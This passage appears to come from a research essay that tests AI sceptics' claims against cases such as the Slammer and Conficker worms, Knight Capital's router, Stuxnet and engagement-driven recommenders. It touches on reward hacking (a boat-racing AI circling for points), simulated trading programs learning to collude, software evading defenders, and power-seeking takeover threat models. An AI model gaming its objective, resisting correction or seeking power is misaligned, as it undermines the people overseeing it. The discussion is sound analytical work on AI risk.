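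These breakers would not have saved Knight, because they respond to the price of a stock or an index, not to one firm's losses. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks Knight had bought and sold, since most of the prices had not moved far enough to count as obvious errors. Knight needed a limit on its own orders that would have cut SMARS off automatically. The SEC also found that comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have been a useful check. The 2010 rule already required brokers to have controls like these.

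## Did these systems pursue goals, or only the people behind them?

People naturally say that Slammer was trying to spread, or that the fund's algorithm was determined to sell. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a paper about whether language models understand anything, compares this kind of talk to complaining that a chainsaw doesn't want to start. People who say that don't think the saw is conscious, but find it easier than working out what has gone wrong inside it. Talking this way about software can mislead, because the dispute over these cases is partly about whose goals were involved. A sceptic can accept that all the damage happened and still say that the programs were only instruments, and that the goals and the understanding belonged to the people who wrote them.

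### What the programs adjusted and what they tracked

People who say that a program has a goal may mean optimization, in which a process of search, learning or selection raises some quantity. They may also mean that the program adjusts its behaviour to maintain an outcome when conditions change, or that its internal state tracks the thing it affects. A system can do some of these without the others. A thermostat tracks the temperature and runs the heating for longer on a cold day, but it doesn't optimize, because it never searches for a better setting.

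Slammer did none of these things. Its copies multiplied, but they were identical, so selection could not act on them. No copy corrected the faulty random-number routine that kept it from reaching part of the internet.

The 2010 execution algorithm was more like the thermostat. It sold faster when trading volume rose and slower when it fell, which kept its share of the volume steady, but it did nothing to stabilize the price.

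Knight's router had once been able to adjust too, but it lost that ability in 2005, when Knight moved the count that made it stop. On the day of the failure, staff had some of the information the router lacked. The SEC found that senior staff saw positions building up on a monitoring tool as the market opened. But the tool did not show the limit on each account, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shut-offs for some strategies of one of its trading groups, but had connected nothing similar to the router.

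The simulated trading programs that learned to collude were clearly optimizers, because Q-learning raised their profits. Those that relied on a price trigger also changed how they traded after a suspicious price, while those that had merely undervalued heavy trading did not. Neither kind of program recorded what other traders lost.

A recommender optimizes and adjusts. If people tire of one sort of video, new viewing records lower its predicted viewing time and other videos move up. The recommender also tracks the people it may be harming, but only through their reactions.

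| System | Does search, learning or selection raise a quantity? | Does it adjust to keep an outcome? | Does a state track what it harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | No | No | No |
| Execution algorithm of 2010 | No | Yes, its share of trading | No, only trading volume |
| Knight's router | No | Not after the 2005 change | No |
| Learning trading programs (simulated) | Yes, their own profits | With price triggers only | No, only prices and their own profits |
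| Engagement-driven recommender | Yes, clicks or viewing time | Yes, as new records arrive | Partly: reactions, not well-being |

The evidence of harm is strongest for the systems that did not optimize. Slammer and Knight's router certainly did damage, but researchers still dispute how much recommenders have done, and the colluding traders existed only in a simulation. A warning about optimization specifically, if based on these cases, therefore relies on the weaker evidence.

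None of this requires a sharp line between agents and mechanisms. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A light switch that responds to movement has almost no agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks for dust and turns itself on and off has a little, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a limited kind of agent. Brooks used such a machine to show how far robots are from malice. Both judgments can be right, because a system can pursue a goal without malice.

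On this scale the execution algorithm is close to the light switch. Slammer is lower still, since it did not even respond to anything.

### Where the optimization took place

A system's behaviour can result from optimization even if the system does no optimizing itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. Its designer considered possible tools until one worked, and the cap now keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

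Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system's results alone don't determine whether it is an optimizer. Training a neural network to classify images involves a long search for settings that produce few errors, but the finished network generally labels pictures without doing any search of its own.

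Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system pursues a goal, because every behaviour fits some objective. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes an objective that awards 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for doing anything else, but we learn nothing about the cap by saying so. "Maximize infections" describes Slammer only roughly, because a program that searched for ways to infect more machines would have had some way around its faulty random numbers. The objective that fits Slammer exactly is to send whatever Slammer sends, which is as uninformative as the bottle cap's objective.

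Worms and rule-following trading programs are therefore like the bottle cap. People worked out how the programs should behave, and the programs followed their instructions. Knight's router is a less clear case, because nobody had chosen what it did on 1 August 2012.

A recommender involves optimization at two points. Training searches for settings that predict people's reactions accurately, and the program then picks the highest-scoring posts for each feed. This second step meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches possible outputs for those that score well on an explicit measure. The search is very shallow, though, since the program compares the items on a list and need not work out what will follow from showing any of them. The model that makes the predictions, like the image classifier, may not search for anything.

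A recommender can learn to raise viewing time over many steps without planning. Once Q-learning has given a high value to showing item C before B, as in the earlier example, the program can look up that value without predicting what the viewer will do next. Engineers can also add planning. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a Q-learning system that searches a tree of possible futures when it calculates its values. A user would have trouble telling from the feed alone which kind of system produced it.

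Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which mostly carry out routines that evolution has selected, with people, who can also search for new ways to get what they want. The difference shows when circumstances change. A plant in the wrong climate keeps doing what worked for its ancestors, and in much the same way, a trading program with a fixed rule keeps following it in a market with no buyers. A system can therefore do harm without being good at finding new plans, and its inability to find one may be the cause of the harm.

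### The recommender as an adversary

Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* describes more fully how a recommender resembles an agent. The example is a neural network trained with reinforcement learning to choose videos that maximize viewing time on a platform like YouTube. Crook rates it on eight dimensions drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology and other fields.

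A recommender scores highest on goal-directedness, because training directs all its choices at one measure, and on structural coherence, because training adjusts all its parts together. It scores fairly well on learning and flexibility. Its scores for autonomy and temporal coherence are low to moderate, because it works without supervision but acts only when a user arrives, and it has no lasting memory to give it an identity over time. It scores very low on embodiment and reflexivity (the ability to reflect on one's own goals). These scores are rough judgments, not measurements, as Crook says of the chart that compares this profile with those of a person, a bacterium and an industrial robot.

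Crook is interested in software that can learn and adapt but shows few of the signs by which people recognise an agent. Those signs are largely a body, unprompted movement and persistence over time. Learning and flexibility are harder to see, but they do much to make an agent hard to deal with. A runner who meets a growling dog will slow down or go another way. A recommender feed gives no such warning, so people may be dealing with a capable opponent without realising it.

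"Opponent" here has a technical meaning. One system is adversarial to another if it behaves "as if" it were maximizing a measure that depends on the other system acting against that other system's higher-order goals. A person's higher-order goals are the aims they choose on reflection and try to live by, such as looking after their health or their friendships. A person acts against such a goal by doing something that makes it less likely to be met than a reasonable alternative would. Because the definition only requires the recommender to behave "as if" it were maximizing such a measure, the recommender need not represent anybody's goals.

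The toy feed from earlier fits this definition only because its viewers spent longer on what they regretted. With different viewers, the same code might not be an adversary. Crook accepts that adversariality is a relation between two systems, not a property of one. So nobody can tell whether a recommender is adversarial from its objective alone. They also need to know what its users want and how they behave, and the experiments on real feeds had mixed results.

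The definition is also broad enough to include a slot machine, which follows a fixed rule but brings in more money the longer people play against their better judgment. Crook therefore adds conditions to explain why a recommender's agent-like features matter. The harm must depend on those features, which excludes simple systems that malfunction, as Knight's router did. The harm must also depend on the user failing to recognise the system as an agent.

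Crook calls that last condition the most contentious, and the evidence for it is thin. Experiments have found that people respond differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it, but this doesn't show that people would scroll less if they thought of their feed as an agent. Researchers could test that, for instance by giving some users clear signs that they were dealing with an agent. Crook asks for more experiments of this kind, though their results would not affect the account of what a recommender is like.

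### Competence without comprehension

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Dennett calls this kind of skill "competence without comprehension" and traces the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Many had degrees in mathematics, and all of them knew what arithmetic was. Turing realised that they didn't need this knowledge, because each step depended only on the symbols in front of them and on a simple state of mind. A machine that knew nothing about numbers could therefore go through the same steps.

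Darwin showed that natural selection could produce good designs without a designer. Dennett's example is the cuckoo chick, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. That is a good reason to push them out, but it is not represented in the chick or anywhere else in nature. The cuckoo is a good comparison for a recommender because a selection process shaped its behaviour, and because it destroys its host's eggs without understanding how it benefits.

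Dennett, however, does not offer the phrase as a final description of machines. He writes that people may insist on it, but that denying that machines comprehend anything "sounds less and less persuasive" as their competence grows. He thinks comprehension comes in degrees, and that nature builds it from parts that have none, such as the proteins in a cell. He uses the term "mind creationists" for thinkers, including Searle, who believe that no series of mechanical steps, however long, could lead to a mind.

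So he would agree with the critics that something can be skilled and harmful without understanding what it does. He would not agree that software never understands anything, a claim the critics grant only for the sake of argument. This disagreement doesn't matter for a worm as simple as Slammer, but it might matter considerably for a recommender that uses a language model to judge a post's content.

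Dennett also contrasts the sieve built by a caddis fly larva with a lobster trap, which helps the sceptic. The sieve catches food in running water, and its design makes sense for much the same reasons as the trap's. Nobody ever thought of the reasons for the sieve, but people thought of most of the reasons for the trap and wrote some of them down in a patent application. Worms and trading programs are like the trap in this respect, since somebody thought about how they should work.

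### Did people supply the understanding?

The sceptic can therefore object that the programmers had the understanding all along. The best example for this objection is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found figures in Stuxnet's code that matched the Iranian centrifuges. The normal speed in the code was within one hertz of the figures two officials gave for these centrifuges, and the highest speed was close to the most their rotors could stand. Stuxnet also checked for particular power-supply devices before doing anything harmful. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected the plant, did not know which devices Iran used there, so if Natanz was the target, the makers of Stuxnet knew things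 about the plant that the inspectors did not.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, came to a similar conclusion about an earlier version of Stuxnet, which he found showed "deep physical and functional knowledge" of the plant. The code kept checking the condition of the equipment it was damaging and seems to have stopped short of a disaster that would have exposed it. By the definition used here, Stuxnet had a little understanding of its own, but it depended heavily on what its makers had known in advance. Iran later changed how many centrifuges it grouped together, and Langner judged that such changes would have made this version useless.

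The amount of damage Stuxnet did is less certain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Centrifuges often broke anyway, but at the highest failure rate that officials quoted, 10% a year, the plant would have lost almost 870 in an ordinary year. Iran replaced more than that within a few months. Its president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period, and Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many of its controllers Stuxnet infected. This uncertainty doesn't affect the point about knowledge, which is based on the code.

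One way to test whether the same explanation works for the other programs is to ask how the harm would have changed if the people behind them had known more. Stuxnet would have been more effective if its makers had known more about Natanz, and it would have done less damage there, or none, if they had known less. In contrast, Morris and Knight would have prevented most of the harm their programs did if they had known more.

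According to the Second Circuit's ruling, Morris had found flaws in a mail program and in another that gave out information about users, and his worm used both to break in. His knowledge explains why the worm spread so well, but not the overload, which he had tried to prevent. If he had better estimated how often the worm would meet its own copies, he would have set the chance of reinfection far below one in seven. The error cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

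The programmers' knowledge explains why Knight's router could send orders so quickly and have exchanges accept them, but not why the firm bought shares that nobody there wanted. There would probably have been no loss if one technician had known that the eighth server still had the old code.

Nobody designed the failure at Knight. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* criticises Dennett for crediting human designers with the foresight he denies to nature. Dennett contrasts Antoni Gaudí, who planned his basilica in Barcelona, with termites, which build similar-looking structures that none of them has planned. The software at Knight was closer to the termites' work than Dennett's contrast would suggest. People there had made separate changes to it over nine years, each for a purpose, but nobody had thought about what the changes would do together.

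A sceptic could point out that ignorance and carelessness are human failings too, which is a good reason to hold people responsible. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and the SEC fined Knight. But the grounding requirement concerns understanding, not blame. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that human intentions lay behind both programs, and those intentions explain why the programs were running. However, nobody had planned the harm, so those intentions don't supply any understanding that guided the programs to it.

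The mutual fund chose the rule for its 2010 sale, but there is no sign that it meant to upset the whole market. Nobody has identified who wrote Slammer, so we cannot say which of the worm's effects were intended.

A company that learned that its recommender made people miserable might change the ranking, or it might keep it for the revenue. Its engineers chose viewing time as the measure and understood very well what they were asking for, but they didn't pick the posts. The program identified which posts held people's attention, and it could do so without anyone at the company knowing why those posts worked.

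### How much contact does a recommender have with the world?

Another way to defend the grounding requirement against the example of recommenders is to argue that recommenders are grounded. A recommender takes in information about the world through records of what people watched, and acts on the world by changing what they see next. It could therefore count as grounded even if grounding needs perception and action, although people who hold that view usually have robots in mind.

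Chai and Railton describe a case that supports this reply, in which "smart glasses" guide their wearer through a task. The software cannot move anything itself, but it observes what the wearer does and adapts its instructions, and they hold that it gains grounding from this feedback. A recommender likewise acts only through people. They also cite a principle from control theory, the study of how to keep a process on course, that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates. If that is right, a recommender that reliably increases viewing time must contain some sort of model of people's viewing behavior.

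So the reply is partly right, and recommenders are poor examples of machines with no contact with the world. But under the principle, a system needs a model only of what it regulates, not of everything else it affects. The viewing times in the toy feed would have been the same if viewers had loved every minute of B, so they give the program no information about the viewers' regret.

Chai and Railton acknowledge that behaviour is usually not enough to settle what someone believes or wants, but they add that people have the same difficulty with one another and still manage. People can draw on their similar bodies and childhoods, though, and they can ask each other. A recommender that ranks only by viewing time has no such body or childhood, and nobody can ask it what it wants.

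A defender of the requirement for grounded understanding could argue that recording how long someone watches is enough contact with that person to meet it. Machines would then meet the requirement very easily, so it would give people little reason to feel safe from them. The argument also doesn't apply to Slammer, which sent out copies of itself and never received a response.

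## Which claims about understanding do the cases refute?

One death cap refutes the claim that all mushrooms are safe to eat, whether or not it looks like the mushroom on somebody's plate. A worm can refute a general claim about machines in the same way, provided that it lacks what the claim calls necessary and still does what the claim calls impossible. Whether it does depends on what exactly the claim rules out. There are at least four versions:

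- The harm claim: without understanding, a machine can do no large harm.
- The goal claim: without understanding, a machine can do no large harm by pursuing a goal.
- The resistance claim: without understanding, a machine cannot keep pursuing a goal while people try to stop it.
- The power claim: without understanding, a machine cannot go on gaining power over the physical world without limit.

A machine has to do more to refute the claims further down the list. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents or misuse from AI systems that adopt goals against human interests, and notes that the two assume different capabilities. The harm claim covers accidents, and the other three are about goals and power.

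### Large harm

The cases refute the claim that software must understand what it is doing to cause large harm. WannaCry forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, though its code contained nothing about patients. Knight Capital's order router is an even clearer case, because it held no information about the firm's losses and nobody intended them.

Someone defending the claim that large harm requires understanding could say that "large" means millions of deaths, which none of the cases comes near. But they would then have to explain why killing a million people requires understanding when shutting down a hospital doesn't. The size of the harm seems to depend much more on what people have connected the program to than on whether it understands anything. An essay in Noema that argues for keeping attention on present-day AI makes this point with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*,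 which sets off its bombs whenever certain conditions hold. The machine is fictional, but building one would take only sensors, a rule and bombs, all of which exist.

### What about avalanches?

A sceptic can accept everything said about worms and reply that it is trivial, because mindless things have always done harm. Avalanches kill about a hundred people a year in the Alps, and nobody treats this as evidence about dangerous agents. On this view, the worry about AI is about machines that work towards an end, and harm alone is no evidence about such machines.

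This objection is right about Knight. A router that was better at filling customers' orders would have stopped when it had filled them, and Knight would have lost nothing.

When a system is directed at a measure that leaves out something people care about, improvement can have the opposite effect. In the toy feed described earlier, the viewer values each A item at +1 and each B item at −1, but watches B for longer. Suppose the recommender correctly identifies the item with the longer viewing time in a share *q* of its ten slots. The total value to the viewer is then

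10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*

A recommender that guesses at random has *q* = 0.5, and the viewer breaks even. The viewer's total falls to −6 at *q* = 0.8 and to −10 with perfect prediction, so every improvement in prediction makes the viewer worse off. Extra snow also makes an avalanche more destructive, but it doesn't steer the avalanche toward a village.

Directed systems differ from avalanches because more capability can make their harm worse. The Slammer worm falls between the two. It had no goal of its own, but somebody had designed it to spread, so a version with a working random number generator would have reached more machines.

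This reply fails, though, if people spend longest on what they are glad to have watched. Optimising an incomplete measure can also do good at first, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. A sceptic can also ask how far capability can rise without understanding. Getting from *q* = 0.8 to *q* = 1 might require a model of why people watch what they watch. If so, the most harmful recommenders would understand something about their viewers, so they would no longer be counterexamples.

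### Large harm from pursuing a goal

To refute the goal claim, a single system has to pursue a goal, do large harm by pursuing it, and lack understanding. Worms did large harm without pursuing a goal. The AI in a boat-racing game that Mueller studied pursued a goal very effectively but hurt nobody. According to Georgia Tech, it discovered that it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race.

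The answer depends heavily on what counts as pursuing a goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. Near the far end, a system buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

If a thermostat counts as having a goal, the execution algorithm of 2010 may already refute the goal claim. It kept to a steady share of trading, which probably set off a crash. But share prices soon recovered, so whether the harm was large is debatable. Few sceptics would also agree that a thermostat has goals in the sense they care about.

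If pursuing a goal requires learning, the cases that could refute the goal claim are recommenders and the trading programs that learned to collude. But the trading programs existed only in a simulation, and the evidence of harm from real feeds is weak. A defender can add that a recommender understands a little, since it tracks people's reactions. The goal claim is therefore in doubt but not refuted. It would be refuted if researchers showed that a feed ranked only by predicted behaviour had seriously hurt many people who would have been fine with a chronological one. The harm in Myanmar was large enough, but nobody has been able to work out how much of it the ranking caused.

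### Conficker and the people who fought it

The Conficker worm is a better test of the resistance claim than Slammer, which had infected nearly everything it could before anyone responded. Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and built a botnet, a network of infected computers that someone can control remotely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how security firms, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains tried to stop the worm.

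Each day the machines infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's unknown author or authors needed to register only one of those names to reach the whole network, so the Conficker Working Group set out each day to register or block all 250 first. A security firm, FireEye, had tried this against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's authors regained control.

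The author responded with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April 2009 it generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' cooperation.

The longer list also had a cost for the author. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If the author had managed to register one name a day for thirty days, the share of machines reached would have been

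1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

With the old list, the author could have used a single name the group missed to reach every infected machine that went online that day. But machines with Conficker C could also pass updates directly to one another, without using any domain, so some members of the group suspected that the author had made the list so long mainly to waste their time.

A year after the outbreak began, between five and thirteen million computers still carried an early version of Conficker. The Working Group regarded these remaining infections as its biggest failure, and keeping the author from controlling the botnet as its biggest success. The Rendon Group based its account largely on interviews with fifteen members, who were judging their own work. The success was also incomplete, since nearly a million machines had updated to Conficker C despite the blocking. In April 2009 the author apparently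 let a criminal group use some of these machines to sell fake antivirus software. The author doesn't seem to have tried very hard to do anything worse, so nobody knows whether the blocking would have stopped a more determined effort.

Conficker lasted mostly because owners did not patch or clean their machines. It also had defences, such as a routine in Conficker C that checked every second for security programs on a list and shut them down. But a person had to write that list, and the routine did nothing about programs that weren't on it.

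The worm could not adjust when defenders did something unforeseen. Its first version relied on a file from a public website that matched internet addresses to places. Researchers cut off access to the file, which may have slowed the spread. No copy of the worm looked for the file elsewhere, and the author solved the problem by building it into the next version. This fits Grace's expectation that a machine made entirely of reflexes may reliably bring something about in familiar conditions but will not find new ways to do it. The worm and its author together held out against people trying to stop them, but this does not refute the resistance claim, because the author, who understood the situation very well, did the adapting.

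### Bacteria that resist drugs

Drug-resistant bacteria are a harder case for the sceptic, because no one designs their adaptations. They need no information about the drug or the doctor to become resistant. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all but ten. If those ten double every half hour, there are a billion again in a little over thirteen hours, and the drug no longer works.

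Doctors began using methicillin in 1959 against staphylococci that had become resistant to penicillin, and British researchers found strains resistant to methicillin within two years. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that bacterial resistance had directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

People can use foresight against bacteria, which have none. If resisting two drugs requires two independent mutations, only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ will have both, so among patients who each carry a billion bacteria, about one in ten million would have such a bacterium. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. Strains that resist the main drugs have evolved anyway, often where patients received too few drugs at a time or stopped taking them early.

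Natural selection is optimization by the definition used here, although it is doubtful whether a population of bacteria has a goal. Bacteria aren't machines, so they don't refute the resistance claim as worded. But they can resist people without understanding anything, which makes it much harder to explain why a machine would need understanding to do the same.

A machine could do the same if it copied itself quickly, in huge numbers, with small errors that occasionally helped. The worms in these cases did not evolve this way, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. A recommender comes somewhat closer. If moderators remove one kind of provocative post, the same ranking formula will move up whatever else holds people's attention longest. The recommender can get around a partial obstacle in this way, but it can't stop the company from changing the formula or switching it off.

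### Power without limit

Of the four claims, the power claim is the one the cases give the least reason to reject. Once Slammer had run out of vulnerable machines, it could have spread further only if a person had found another flaw and added code to the worm to exploit it.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies to the argument that software can act only through "embodied actuators", such as motors, by saying that this argument ignores how connected the modern world is. WannaCry partly supports that reply, but it only stopped hospital equipment from working. A program can disable a scanner without any information about what the scanner is for. It would need that information to use the scanner for some further purpose, as Stuxnet needed its makers' knowledge of centrifuges. The cases are good evidence that software can break physical equipment without understanding it,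 but not that software can gain increasing control over equipment without understanding it.

Grace explains why a strongly goal-directed system might want control of everything. A system that always takes the action that best serves its goal has a reason to acquire anything useful, which puts it in conflict with everyone else who needs the same things. If one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, they could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them. This reasoning is weaker for short-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better. Slammer, Knight's router and the 2010 algorithm planned even less far ahead than the chess player. Grace considers how much goal-directedness a disaster would take to be an open empirical question, and these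 cases don't resolve it.

Photosynthetic bacteria are a partial counterexample here too. They filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, which is about as much power over the physical world as anything has ever had. But this took many millions of years, so the example is little help in judging a machine that people could switch off within a week.

### Which sceptics do the cases touch?

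WannaCry and the other cases do not refute Searle. He accepts that robots could be programmed to kill, so he already rejects the claim that software must understand something to do great harm. He denies that machines could have real malice, and none of these programs had any.

Jaeger rejects the harm claim just as plainly. He thinks the danger of AI lies in deceptive uses of narrow systems, calls regulation urgent, and wants designers to make algorithms clearly distinguishable from real agents. He maintains that algorithms have no goals of their own. A worm does not contradict this, because somebody wrote it to spread. Resistant bacteria do not contradict it either, because he counts bacteria as agents.

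In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, accepts the Chinese room and argues that computers will never have understanding, consciousness or mathematical insight. He thinks a robot would have no basis for trying to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to. But he also sits on a committee that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, and he fears that badly designed weapons systems facing each other could escalate a minor incident into a catastrophe. A shorter version, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, concludes that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming more intelligent than people.

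Bishop's light-hearted example is a book about flies that two pricing programs on Amazon drove up to $23,698,655.93 in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by nearly 1.27, so a price of $35 would pass $23 million in fewer than sixty rounds. Both rules look sensible if the other seller's price stays fixed. Bishop's own examples support much of the case against the harm claim.

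Landgrebe and Smith don't hold the harm claim either, and they cite Amazon's March 2026 outages as an example of the trouble AI-written code can cause. But their view that AI will never become uncontrollable commits them to something like the resistance and power claims. Slammer was beyond anyone's control for a few minutes, which counts against a literal reading of "never", but they presumably mean a more lasting loss of control. According to the University at Buffalo, their book also calls projections of self-replicating machines unjustifiable. Worms don't refute that, because they replicate only as software.

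Landgrebe and Smith's position is weaker where it moves from "no general intelligence" to "no fear". They accept that computers can partly emulate complex systems, as weather forecasts do. Airlines and armies plan by these forecasts, so a partial emulation can be powerful enough to matter. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts their mathematics but asks whether ruling the world requires general intelligence. He doesn't mean "rule" literally, so he doesn't dispute the claim about power. He worries that people who rely on machines lose their own skills. In 1995 the satellite navigation antenna on the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* came out of position. The crew trusted the wrong readings for about thirty hours, until the ship ran onto a sandbank.

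An essay published by Fortune (2023) comes close to the goal and power claims, arguing that AI lacks the judgment to plan goals and subordinate goals, and lacks autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure. The point about access is weak, because worms have repeatedly got into infrastructure without anyone granting them access. The cases don't bear on planning, but AI agents have become much better at it since 2023.

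The cases are more of a problem for Mueller, who says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that is doing something wrong. That was true of the boat game, where the researchers had access to the program. With Conficker, a fix existed before the worm did, but millions of machines stayed infected because the people who knew how to repair them didn't own them. Mueller could reply that the owners were free to act, and that no program was stopping most of them. He also says that losing control for good would require physical capabilities such as robots. This is a form of the power claim, which the cases don't count against.

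The cases count most strongly against the broader conclusion Brooks drew from his argument about malevolence, though they don't refute the argument itself. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he told everybody to relax because, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and robots using it would be useful tools. The Slammer worm had far less intentionality than a lizard, yet it cut emergency operators off from their terminals.

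## Where does the comparison with advanced AI break down?

Worms, recommenders and trading programs differ from advanced AI in several ways that limit their use as a guide to how it might behave. Each program did one job, made no plans and did not respond to countermeasures. People built and maintained the equipment the programs ran on, and could repair most of the damage. Sceptics and people who fear advanced AI largely agree about these limits but draw opposite conclusions from them.

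### What the old systems could not do

Slammer could enter only machines with a flaw in one Microsoft product, and Knight's router could only trade shares. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about specialised AI because he thought practical uses of general AI were probably decades away. Five years later, general-purpose language models can write software, answer medical questions and break into computer networks.

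None of the programs chose a course of action by comparing the consequences of different options. The learning programs in the simulations came closest, since they could find a profitable sequence of actions, but they found it by repeating the same situation many times. They could not have worked out in advance what to do in a new situation.

The programs also did not adapt on their own when people acted against them. Slammer's copies kept sending the same message after network operators began filtering it out. Conficker changed in response to its opponents only because its author rewrote it.

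Dependence on infrastructure is a less useful difference, because advanced AI depends on it too, probably more heavily. Slammer was 376 bytes long and ran on ordinary servers. A language model with 500 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and it needs expensive chips. A gigabit-per-second line could send Slammer in about three microseconds but would need more than an hour to send the model. A model of that size could not spread the way Slammer did, and the owners of the chips could switch them off. But a small program can send questions to a large model running somewhere else. A system that represented its own dependence on the chips might also try to protect its access to them, which no worm could do.

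The damage was limited in most cases, though repair sometimes depended on luck, as when a power cut in Ghana protected the server that Maersk needed. This is good evidence about software of this kind, even though nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. People would have survived to record a worm that closed a country's hospitals for a year, and no worm has done that. Whether the limited damage is also evidence about advanced AI depends on how much the other differences matter.

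### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Mueller says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that goes wrong, and would expect people to notice and correct the faults of advanced AI too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a much fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

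They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use the products. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex system, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis.

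Narayanan and Kapoor expect new rules to follow when automation causes trouble, and cite the crash of 2010, which led to circuit breakers. They also want to limit what a capable system can do, whatever its aims. They recommend monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege" (giving each program only the access its task requires), and controls of this kind would have saved Knight.

They doubt a catastrophe mainly because people won't trust a system with important tasks until it has done well at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

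The older cases support this argument only in part. Tests can catch only the faults that appear during testing, and Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years before anything triggered it. People must also consider the behavior they find to be a fault. A recommender that keeps people watching videos they regret would pass any test that measured only viewing time. Even fixing a fault may not prevent harm, since Microsoft had issued patches before Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry spread.

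Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media has gone worse than transport. When a car fails, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a feed is much harder to trace, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a substantial concession. It means that people may fail to correct a harmful system for years because they can't agree that it is harmful.

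Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider. This is the risk that an advanced AI will act against the intentions of its developers or users, with disastrous results. They use "speculative" to mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that more research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which early in 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and astronomers had good reason to keep watching YR4 while they were unsure.

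In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI beginning to improve itself repeatedly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reply's author would like that too, but this is separate from whether the essay is true.

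### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is much more worried than the sceptics, but he agrees with them about systems like those in these cases. He says an AI that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened humanity's survival. He compares it to nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In a note, he calls computer viruses a closer analogy to the AI he fears, since people have optimized them to replicate, but says they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

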